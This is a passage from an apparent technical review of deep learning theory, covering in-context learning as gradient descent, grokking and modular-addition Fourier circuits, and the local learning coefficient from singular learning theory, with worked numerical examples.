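where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input *x* is then

*w*·*x* = η Σ *y*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>·*x*).

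An attention layer can compute this sum directly. Its query is *x*, its keys are the *x*<sub>i</sub>, and it sums the answers *y*<sub>i</sub>, each weighted in proportion to the dot product of *x* and *x*<sub>i</sub>. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, *w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues first constructed weights that make a linear self-attention layer perform a step of gradient descent on a regression problem given in the context. They then trained small transformers on such problems and found that the trained models behaved almost identically to the construction. No probe or attention map had suggested the idea. They compared their result with induction heads only afterwards, and argued that an induction head could be a special case. Both mechanisms compare the current item with earlier ones and combine the information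 paired with those earlier items. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the account to classification and to softmax attention, replacing the dot product with a more general measure of similarity.

The gradient descent theory derives the algorithm more completely than the induction head explanation does, but for much simpler problems. A transformer can run gradient descent on a regression task, which is only weak evidence that a language model does so when it processes a prompt.

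### Why in-context learning fades

In 2023 Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can disappear if training continues. Their networks classified images using labelled examples in the prompt, but the same labels recurred throughout training, so a network could also store them in its weights. It first relied on the prompt and later switched to the labels stored in its weights. This switch requires a task small enough to memorise. In the usual set-up of *Softmax ≥ Linear*, training includes about 410 million (200,000 × 2,048) different labelling rules, too many for the weights to store.

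*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduced the change in a simpler setting and found that the later strategy still uses part of the prompt. The network limits its answer to the labels in the prompt, then selects one using what it has memorised about the image. Exchanging the labels in the prompt distinguishes the two strategies, because the answer changes only if the network uses the prompt's pairing of images with labels. The strategies overlapped from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

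*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarises one explanation of the change, a model by Nguyen and Reddy. In this model, the network learns the induction mechanism faster than it memorises, but a penalty on the weights behind that mechanism can later cause memorisation to replace it. Another account in the same summary is that the network at first predicts rare classes better from the prompt, then does better from memory once it has seen enough of them.

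Induction heads can't fully explain the fading, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it in a one-layer transformer that never forms them. The paper proposes that training trades a solution's loss against its complexity. Suppose a general rule has a loss of 0.15 per example and a complexity penalty of 1,000, while a memorised table has a loss of 0.10 and a penalty of 5,000. The table's loss is lower by 0.05 per example, so after 80,000 examples its total advantage in loss outweighs its extra penalty of 4,000.

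The order can also reverse. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found the usual fading in image classification, but on a task of predicting points on sine waves, networks relied on their weights first and used the prompt only later. A theory of fading therefore has to predict from the task which strategy comes first. In the example above, the table would come first if it were simpler but less accurate than the rule.

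*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains in-context learning without referring to heads or circuits. It addresses why a network trained on a finite set of tasks generalises to new tasks before it memorises the training ones, even though memorising gives the lowest training loss. The paper argues that a partly trained network captures only a simplified version of the memorising predictor, which keeps coarse statistics of the training tasks, such as their average and spread, but loses the details that distinguish one task from another. A hundred tasks drawn at random have roughly the same coarse statistics as the full distribution of tasks, so the simplified predictor also works on new ones. As training adds the details, the network begins to memorise. The derivation applies to models that don't learn features, but the paper finds that transformers, which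 do, pass through the same simplified solution.

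## Modular addition circuits and theories of grokking

Some networks learn in the opposite order, memorising first and generalising much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables where every number was an arbitrary symbol. One table covered division modulo 97. (Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2.) A network trained on half of this table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half for 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect there only around step 1,000,000.

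Power and colleagues called this grokking. They needed no interpretability method to find it, only continued testing of the network. The improvement was surprising because the training loss could hardly fall any further. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the network trained on about 25–30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing another 1% lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Five such reductions would make it five to eight times as long.

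They also plotted the output vectors of networks that had learned modular addition, and in some of them the numbers lay around a circle.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network uses such a circle for. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The model fitted these quickly but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get nearly all the other sums right.

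The algorithm they found is easier to follow modulo 7. Place the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle, 51.4° apart, so that 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

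sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

For 3 + 6 the first gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°. The network then compares this position with that of every possible answer *c*, which gives the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 7).

The frequency *k* is how many places around the circle each number is from the one before it. With *k* = 2, for example, 1 is where 2 would be with *k* = 1.

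| Answer *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Sum of scores for *k* = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Modulo 113, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. Adding several frequencies helps because their waves peak together only at the correct answer. The transformer used five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

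The evidence for this circuit is unusually complete. Waves at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a single frequency. Removing any of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits had been making the predictions slightly worse. The input vectors also contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used, another case of readable information that hardly affects the output.

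Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same structure with other random starting weights, other primes and other numbers of layers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network, a quite different architecture, and confirms by intervening on the weights that accuracy depends on these frequencies. The use of a few frequencies is therefore stable across networks, but the particular five are better regarded as specific to one network.

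### Three phases behind one jump

Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far it had developed at any point in training. They defined two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss that remains when researchers delete everything from the logits except a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It is low if the circuit can do the task without help.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when researchers delete only the key frequencies. It is low if the network has memorised the examples, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

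| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while test loss and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink, while training and test loss barely move |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink sharply |

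For 8,000 epochs the network was replacing one solution with another, but this did not show in its answers to new sums. In an invented example, the circuit adds 3 to the correct logit on a sum the network hasn't seen, while leftovers from memorisation add 5 to a wrong one, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the circuit's contribution slowly rises to 4 and the contribution from memorisation slowly falls below 4, the answer suddenly becomes correct. When this happens to thousands of sums at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

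To see these phases, researchers needed both the circuit and the finished network, because the key frequencies are known only at the end of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when a jump will come. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, measured how concentrated each neuron's weights are in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the key frequencies in advance. This concentration rises from the beginning of training, but researchers still have to know that frequencies matter. The right measure can also differ for other operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies tracked progress well for addition, while for multiplication a better sign was whether the weights favoured sines or cosines.

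### Why the features are waves

The circuit shows what the network learned but not why training led to it. Gromov took a first step toward explaining this by writing down weights that solve modular addition. He cites an August 2022 post by Nanda and Tom Lieberum that had already described the transformer's algorithm.

His network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. For the sum *a* + *b* modulo *p*, a neuron with frequency *k* computes

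[cos(2π*ka*/*p* + φ₁) + cos(2π*kb*/*p* + φ₂)]²,

where φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. Multiplying out the square produces several terms, including cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p* + φ₁ + φ₂). The neuron's output weight for answer *c* is another wave with its own shift, φ₃. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the shifts cancel in exactly one term, which is the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) from the table. Every other term keeps a random shift, so these terms average out over many neurons.

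In networks that Gromov trained by ordinary gradient descent, the three shifts nearly satisfied this condition. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the solution to sums of more than two numbers and finds similar weights in trained networks. But a formula for one good solution doesn't explain why training reaches that solution rather than another.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) addressed that question in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, which they present as an explanation of what Nanda and colleagues saw. The margin on one sum is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over all sums. Larger weights would raise the margin trivially, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. An existing theorem shows that when training penalises large weights only very slightly, the best solutions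 have the largest possible margin.

For Gromov's type of network, Morwani and colleagues proved that a neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σ *û*(*j*) *v̂*(*j*) *ŵ*(−*j*),

where the three factors are the strengths of frequency *j* in the neuron's weights for *a*, for *b* and for the answer. Because each term is a product of three strengths, a neuron does best by concentrating on one frequency. If it divided its weights evenly between two without increasing their total square, each strength would fall to 0.71 of its former value and each product to 0.35. The two products would add up to only 0.71.

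The network as a whole has the largest margin when it uses every frequency. In the example modulo 7, a network that used only *k* = 1 would have a margin of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If each of the three frequencies supplied a third of the score, the correct answer would still get 1, but every wrong answer would get −0.17, for a margin of 1.17.

Networks trained under the theorem's conditions approached the predicted margin, and almost all of each neuron's input weights lay in one frequency. In networks with ordinary ReLU neurons, that share was typically around 0.9. The theorem fits the original transformer less well, since that used only five of 56 possible frequencies. This may be partly because the theorem's measure of weight size does not penalise spreading work over more neurons, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Splitting a squaring neuron into two equal ones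 with the same total sum of squares would reduce their joint output by 29%, so weight decay may favour fewer neurons and fewer frequencies.

The margin argument also describes only where training should end. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin and colleagues (2025) analysed the path training takes to get there. They assign each neuron a utility, which measures how much it could contribute to what the network has yet to learn. For modular addition, a frequency's contribution to this utility grows with the cube of its strength in the vectors that encode the numbers. A frequency twice as strong contributes eight times as much, so neurons should learn it first. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis to longer sequences and derives the same greedy order, from the most important frequency to the least. This resembles Saxe and colleagues' result that linear networks learn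 the strongest modes first.

If the encoding gives all frequencies equal strength, as it does when each number is a separate symbol, the starting weights determine which frequencies the network learns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, the component that is largest in a neuron at the start almost always comes to dominate, while the others shrink exponentially. With random starting weights, each component is equally likely to dominate. This would explain why different networks all use waves, but not the same ones.

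*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why these data should lead to waves. It objects to an analysis that begins by splitting the weights into waves, since this presupposes that waves are relevant. It starts from statistics of the training data and examines which of them dominate the gradient. The objection is only partly convincing. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so the split doesn't guarantee that one wave will dominate. But theorists knew the split was useful partly because researchers had already seen the circuit.

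The shape of the waves also seems to depend on the type of neuron. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) compared networks with weights set by hand and found that cosine weights gave the best accuracy with squaring neurons, while square waves on the input side did better with ReLU neurons. Proofs about squaring neurons may therefore predict the right frequencies for the networks people usually train but miss details such as wave shape.

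### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that networks can arrange the numbers on circles and still add them differently. They call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the clock. Their alternative, the pizza, takes the average of the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc it lies in. Its score is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

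The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre. Modulo 7, with *k* = 1, the sums 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 both equal 2, and the clock scores that answer 1 both times. The pizza scores it 0.22 for 3 + 6 and 0.90 for 4 + 5, because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other and their average is close to the centre.

This difference makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart. Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with normal attention and one with fixed attention, both modulo 59. The correct logit depended strongly on *a* − *b* in the fixed-attention model but not in the other. When they kept only one of the fixed-attention model's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%. The clock has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons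 compute easily.

The network switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as the researchers varied its width and the strength of its attention. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used no circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract description of these solutions.

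The clock algorithm therefore describes certain networks correctly but does not describe networks in general well. The theories of feature emergence still largely hold, because both algorithms begin with the same waves. These theories explain the waves better than how later layers use them.

### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the rotation algorithm. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and a representation assigns each operation a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. On their reading, the network turns the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*), and scores each answer *c* by

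tr(*R*(*a*) *R*(*b*) *R*(*c*⁻¹)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* is the correct combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula gives twice the cosine score from before.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposes an interpretation based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, two of the six permutations of three objects leave object 3 in place. These two form a smaller group, and its cosets sort all six permutations by where object 3 ends up. Power and colleagues had already noticed clusters of this kind in a plot of a network's output vectors.

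The same neuron can fit both readings. If the three objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, each permutation rotates or reflects the triangle. Suppose the neuron's weight for a permutation is the dot product of object 3's new and old positions. The weight is 1 for the two permutations that leave object 3 in place and −0.5 for the other four, so the neuron detects a coset. Its weights are also a simple function of the entries in the 2×2 matrices that move the triangle, so it belongs to a representation too.

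If the neuron had tracked a point off the triangle's lines of symmetry, the two permutations in each coset would generally have had different weights, and only the matrix reading would fit. The 2026 proof about group composition favours the matrix reading, which is the broader of the two. It shows that training drives each neuron towards a single representation (and its mirror image), in a form much like this dot product. Coset detectors are then the special case in which the tracked point lies on a line of symmetry. But the dispute was over how the network computes its answer, and the form of the weights doesn't show whether the later steps amount to multiplying matrices or comparing cosets.

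### Why generalisation comes late

None of the theories of waves has to include a delay. The margin theorem even assumes training on every possible sum, so there are no unseen sums to generalise to. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that the delay results from competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, which produces the same logits with smaller weights.

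A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit is equally efficient at any size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs 2 units per example and the generalising circuit needs 3,000 units in total. With 3,800 examples, memorising needs 7,600 units, so the generalising circuit should eventually replace it. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs only 2,000 units, so the network should keep memorising. The two circuits need the same number of units at 1,500 examples, and Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. Grokking occurs above it if the network also learns the memorising circuit faster than the generalising one.

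The theory predicts that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small part of its data, even though nothing in the smaller set contradicts the rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues, who had never seen this effect reported, call it ungrokking. They trained a network on all sums modulo 113 until it got every sum right, then continued with a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero.

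The theory also implies that the critical size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more. The curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly, and similar experiments on other tasks gave similar results. The evidence for a further effect, semi-grokking, is weaker. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with partial accuracy, but the theory is also consistent with one circuit dominating at the end of every run.

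The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found contributed to this theory, but the theory's main test did not require it. Varma and colleagues cite the progress measures as evidence that the generalising circuit forms slowly. To measure that circuit's efficiency separately, they selected networks in which over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric part. The main test was ungrokking, a change in test accuracy that can be measured without knowing the circuit.

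The theory's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, and Gromov observed grokking with plain gradient descent. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest gradient descent may itself be mildly biased towards efficient circuits.

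Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, present a more direct counterexample, a two-layer network that groks modular arithmetic without weight decay while its weights grow. Their own explanation begins with an approximation for small changes in the weights:

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀).

Training is lazy as long as the network's output is approximately linear in its weights around their initial values. The network then fits the data by reweighting the features it started with, which hardly change. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant α makes training lazier. If α is 100, a change in the weights changes the output a hundred times as much, so the network can fit its training data by moving its weights only slightly. It learns new features later, in what Kumar and colleagues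 call the rich regime.

They worked this out for a network learning the square of one hidden combination of *D* inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of *D*² examples to learn this, but one that learns features needs only on the order of *D*. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, a lazy network could therefore fit the training data and still fail on new cases until its features aligned with the hidden combination. In their experiments, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed grokking. They report that changing α alone also removes grokking in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

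This theory did not use the Fourier circuit. Its measure of how well the initial features suit a task requires only the network's initial gradients and the correct answers. The two explanations are also partly compatible. Varma and colleagues list the slow development of generalising circuits as an open puzzle, and a lazy start is one possible reason for it. Their theory uses the efficiency of each circuit to explain which one eventually dominates, a derivation the lazy-to-rich account doesn't provide.

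More recent work has not settled how the two fit together. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reexamines the circuit and describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes the frequencies the network doesn't need. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) states that the causal role of weight size in the delay remains unclear. A general theory would also have to cover models other than neural networks, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Linear regression has no features to learn, so a move from lazy to rich training can't cause grokking there.

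### Grokking beyond arithmetic tables

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on more ordinary tasks involving images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues note that the image, text and molecule networks started with unusually large weights. Kumar and colleagues think large starting weights produce grokking because they make training lazy.

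There are good reasons to expect the effect to be weaker in normal training. Power and colleagues found that with more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible in the limit of unlimited data, because training and test loss are then the same. A language model that sees most of its training text only once is close to that limit. Varma and colleagues add that a sharp jump requires two distinct kinds of circuit with nothing in between, whereas a realistic task involves many circuits that vary in speed and efficiency.

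The Fourier circuit may not carry over to language models either. Researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku found paths that combined last digits with approximate sizes, a combination that the Fourier-based theories don't predict.

Gromov suggests that large networks may grok many small things, each improving the overall loss so little that the loss curve looks smooth. Researchers can't use restricted and excluded loss to test this in a language model, because computing either one requires knowing the finished circuit. Nanda and colleagues concluded that larger models would need progress measures that don't depend on the task.

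## The local learning coefficient, an instrument derived from theory

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how statistical models learn. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics and introduced the learning coefficient in 2001. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the coefficient to individual trained networks and proposed a practical way to estimate it. Researchers can do this without first finding a circuit.

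A model is singular, roughly, if its weights can change without changing what it computes. For example, a linear network with two weights in a row outputs *w*₁*w*₂*x*, so doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the output the same. The weights of larger networks can change in many such ways, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how complex a trained network is.

### Counting the weights that are almost as good

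Singular learning theory measures complexity by how much room there is around a solution. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε<sup>λ</sup> · (−log ε)<sup>*m*−1</sup>.

The exponent λ is the LLC. The number *m*, called the multiplicity, is often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. Four small examples can be worked out by hand, with each weight between −1 and 1:

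| Loss | Volume within ε of the minimum | Volume for ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 2ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | πε | 0.0003 | 1 |
| *w*₁²*w*₂² | 4ε<sup>1/2</sup>(1 − ½ ln ε) | 0.22 | 1/2 |

At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, such as that of *w*² or *w*₁² + *w*₂², λ is half the number of weights. The two-weight linear network has the loss *w*₁²*w*₂², up to a constant factor, when the correct output is always 0. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best weights form a cross instead of a single point. As a result, λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular two-weight model. The extra volume where the arms meet produces the logarithm, so *m* is 2.

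If we halve a small tolerance ε, we need about λ more bits to specify weights that are good enough. A lower λ therefore means a more degenerate solution and, in this sense, a simpler one. λ depends on the data as well as the architecture. It doesn't depend on superficial choices such as the scale of a neuron's input and output weights, because smooth, reversible changes of coordinates alter the constant *c* but not the exponent λ.

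### Why more data can change the solution

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability proportional to its prior probability times e<sup>−*nL*(*w*)</sup>, where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* the average loss on them. Near a minimum, the weights that count are mostly those whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the lowest value. Their volume is roughly *n*<sup>−λ</sup>, so the whole neighbourhood has a probability of roughly e<sup>−*nL*</sup> · *n*<sup>−λ</sup>. The negative logarithm of this is Watanabe's free energy formula:

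*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*.

The learner gives most of its probability to the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy. The loss term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term only logarithmically, so accuracy matters more as data accumulate. If solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 10, the learner favours A when *n* is small and B when *n* is large.

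| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 892 |

A and B are equally probable at about 1,900 examples. With 1,700 examples, A is about 24 times as probable as B, and with 2,100, B is about 40 times as probable as A. So the theory predicts rather sudden moves from simple, less accurate solutions to complex, more accurate ones.

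### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around the trained solution *w*\* and record how much the loss rises:

1. Compute the training loss at *w*\*.
2. Move the weights in many small steps. Each step combines a gradient step on a small batch of data, a pull back towards *w*\*, and random noise:

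   Δ*w* = (η/2) · [−*n*β∇*L*(*w*) + γ(*w*\* − *w*)] + noise, with β = 1 / log *n*.

3. Discard the steps taken before the loss levels off, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at *w*\* and multiply by *n*β:

   λ̂ = *n*β · (average loss − loss at *w*\*).

The simple examples show why this works. Without the pull, the weights spend time at each point in proportion to e<sup>−*n*β*L*(*w*)</sup>. For the loss *w*², the average rise is then 1/(2*n*β), and multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2. For *w*⁴, the average rise is 1/(4*n*β), which gives 1/4. With 10,000 examples, the rises are only 0.00046 and 0.00023. Physicists would recognise the result as a heat capacity, the energy a system takes up for a given amount of random agitation.

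The researcher has to choose the step size η, the strength of the pull γ and the number of steps. According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights don't travel far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the calculation becomes unstable and the estimate may be too high or fail. The pull has to be weak enough for the weights to explore the whole basin. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that it also has to be strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring basins. For the loss *w*² and 10,000 examples, a γ of 1 leaves the estimate at 0.50, while a γ of 1,000 lowers it to 0.34.

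Estimates can be negative, which a true LLC can't be, if sampling moves the weights to a point with lower loss than the starting point. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 and a check on the numerical error of each step. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull toward the starting point leaves the underlying coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions.

### Calibration on deep linear networks

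An instrument with this many settings needs to be tested on networks whose learning coefficient is known. Deep linear networks are suitable because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula that gives their learning coefficient from the layer widths and the rank of the function they compute. The true values are not obvious. In randomly generated networks, for example, the coefficient tends to fall as layers are added, even though the number of weights rises.

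In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) generated 545 such networks, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights and up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range, whether the researchers started from the true weights or from weights found by gradient descent. They tuned the settings separately for each network size.

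Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while Furman and Lau measured the LLC at one of them. They expected the two values to be close but couldn't be certain. The larger limitation is that the networks people use are nonlinear. Furman and Lau say the accuracy of the estimates for these networks can't be checked until mathematicians derive more true values.

For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau could still apply weaker tests, similar to Regnault's comparison of thermometers. In a small ReLU network, two sampling methods gave almost the same estimates. They also rescaled two adjacent layers in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged, using factors that spanned eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, although they had to adjust the step sizes by hand to match the rescaling.

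Later work makes the choice of sampler look more important. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on linear networks of up to 100 million weights and found that the ones that adapt their step size to each weight estimated the LLC best. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a sampler has run long enough when the correct answer is unknown.

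Mathematicians are slowly adding cases against which estimates can be checked. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for a class of nonlinear networks, so an estimate well above it must be wrong. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, calculates exact values at certain points of networks with polynomial activation functions. These results do not yet calibrate the method for transformers, so comparing estimates made with the same settings is safer than relying on any single value.

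### A predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon

The toy model of superposition allows a direct test of the free energy formula. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used a version with six features and two dimensions, in which exactly one feature is present at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are points where the gradient is zero, and calculated exact LLCs for some of them.

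| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with the sixth feature dropped | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon has a higher LLC than the plain pentagon because it fixes the sixth feature's bias and both coordinates of that feature's direction, which the pentagon leaves free. Each of these three parameters adds 1/2 to the LLC.

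Chen and colleagues calculated that a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples, though the exact number depends on smaller terms that the short formula above omits. They then sampled weights from the Bayesian probabilities for different amounts of data and counted the corners of the resulting polygons. The switch appeared between 600 and 700 examples. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make refutable, quantitative predictions like this one, which did not depend on the LLC estimator. But the prediction concerns a Bayesian learner, and developers train networks by gradient descent.

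Chen and colleagues therefore also trained the toy model in the usual way. Training tended to pause at the arrangements they had calculated, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC, which is consistent with the theory. The estimates were negative for the most degenerate arrangements, but they still ranked the arrangements correctly.

However, they never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some runs went from the plain pentagon to a pentagon with a constant guess, which has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss. The leading terms of the free energy formula are therefore always lower for the hexagon. A likely reason for the difference is that gradient descent has to pass through intermediate weights, which may have a high loss, whereas the formula doesn't depend on the path between neighbourhoods.

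Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in ordinary training has a Bayesian counterpart, though some Bayesian transitions may never happen in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for two. Even if the proposal is right, researchers can't use it to predict which of the possible transitions a network will make, or at what step.

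### Stages in the training of small transformers

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training, instead of examining only the finished network. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. They smoothed the resulting curve, used its plateaus to divide training into five stages, and then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

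| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each token |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed, and the LLC fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

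The descriptions in the right-hand column come from other measurements, such as attention scores and comparisons with token frequencies. One could object that the LLC only identifies boundaries that other methods could have found. A researcher with enough measurements to choose from could probably also find one that changes in any given interval. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the LLC can detect a change before anyone understands its mechanism, but they accept that someone then has to interpret it. Similar stages appeared when they retrained the model from different starting points. They also left the last stage unexplained, which suggests they weren't forcing an explanation onto every stage.

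For induction heads, the LLC was hardly necessary, because Olsson and colleagues had already used the loss and attention patterns to find the transition. The LLC was more useful in a second transformer, which had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. After step 40,000, the model's performance on typical inputs kept improving while the estimated LLC dropped markedly. In the same period, many weights in its final rescaling step went to zero, and it got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show clear boundaries between the stages.

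The zeroed weights may partly explain the drop, since the output no longer depends on many other weights that feed into them. But nobody predicted it. In the usual examples of Bayesian transitions, the LLC rises, and deep linear networks also learn increasingly complex functions, one mode after another. A lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the free energy, so the formula allows such a drop but doesn't determine when it should happen. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

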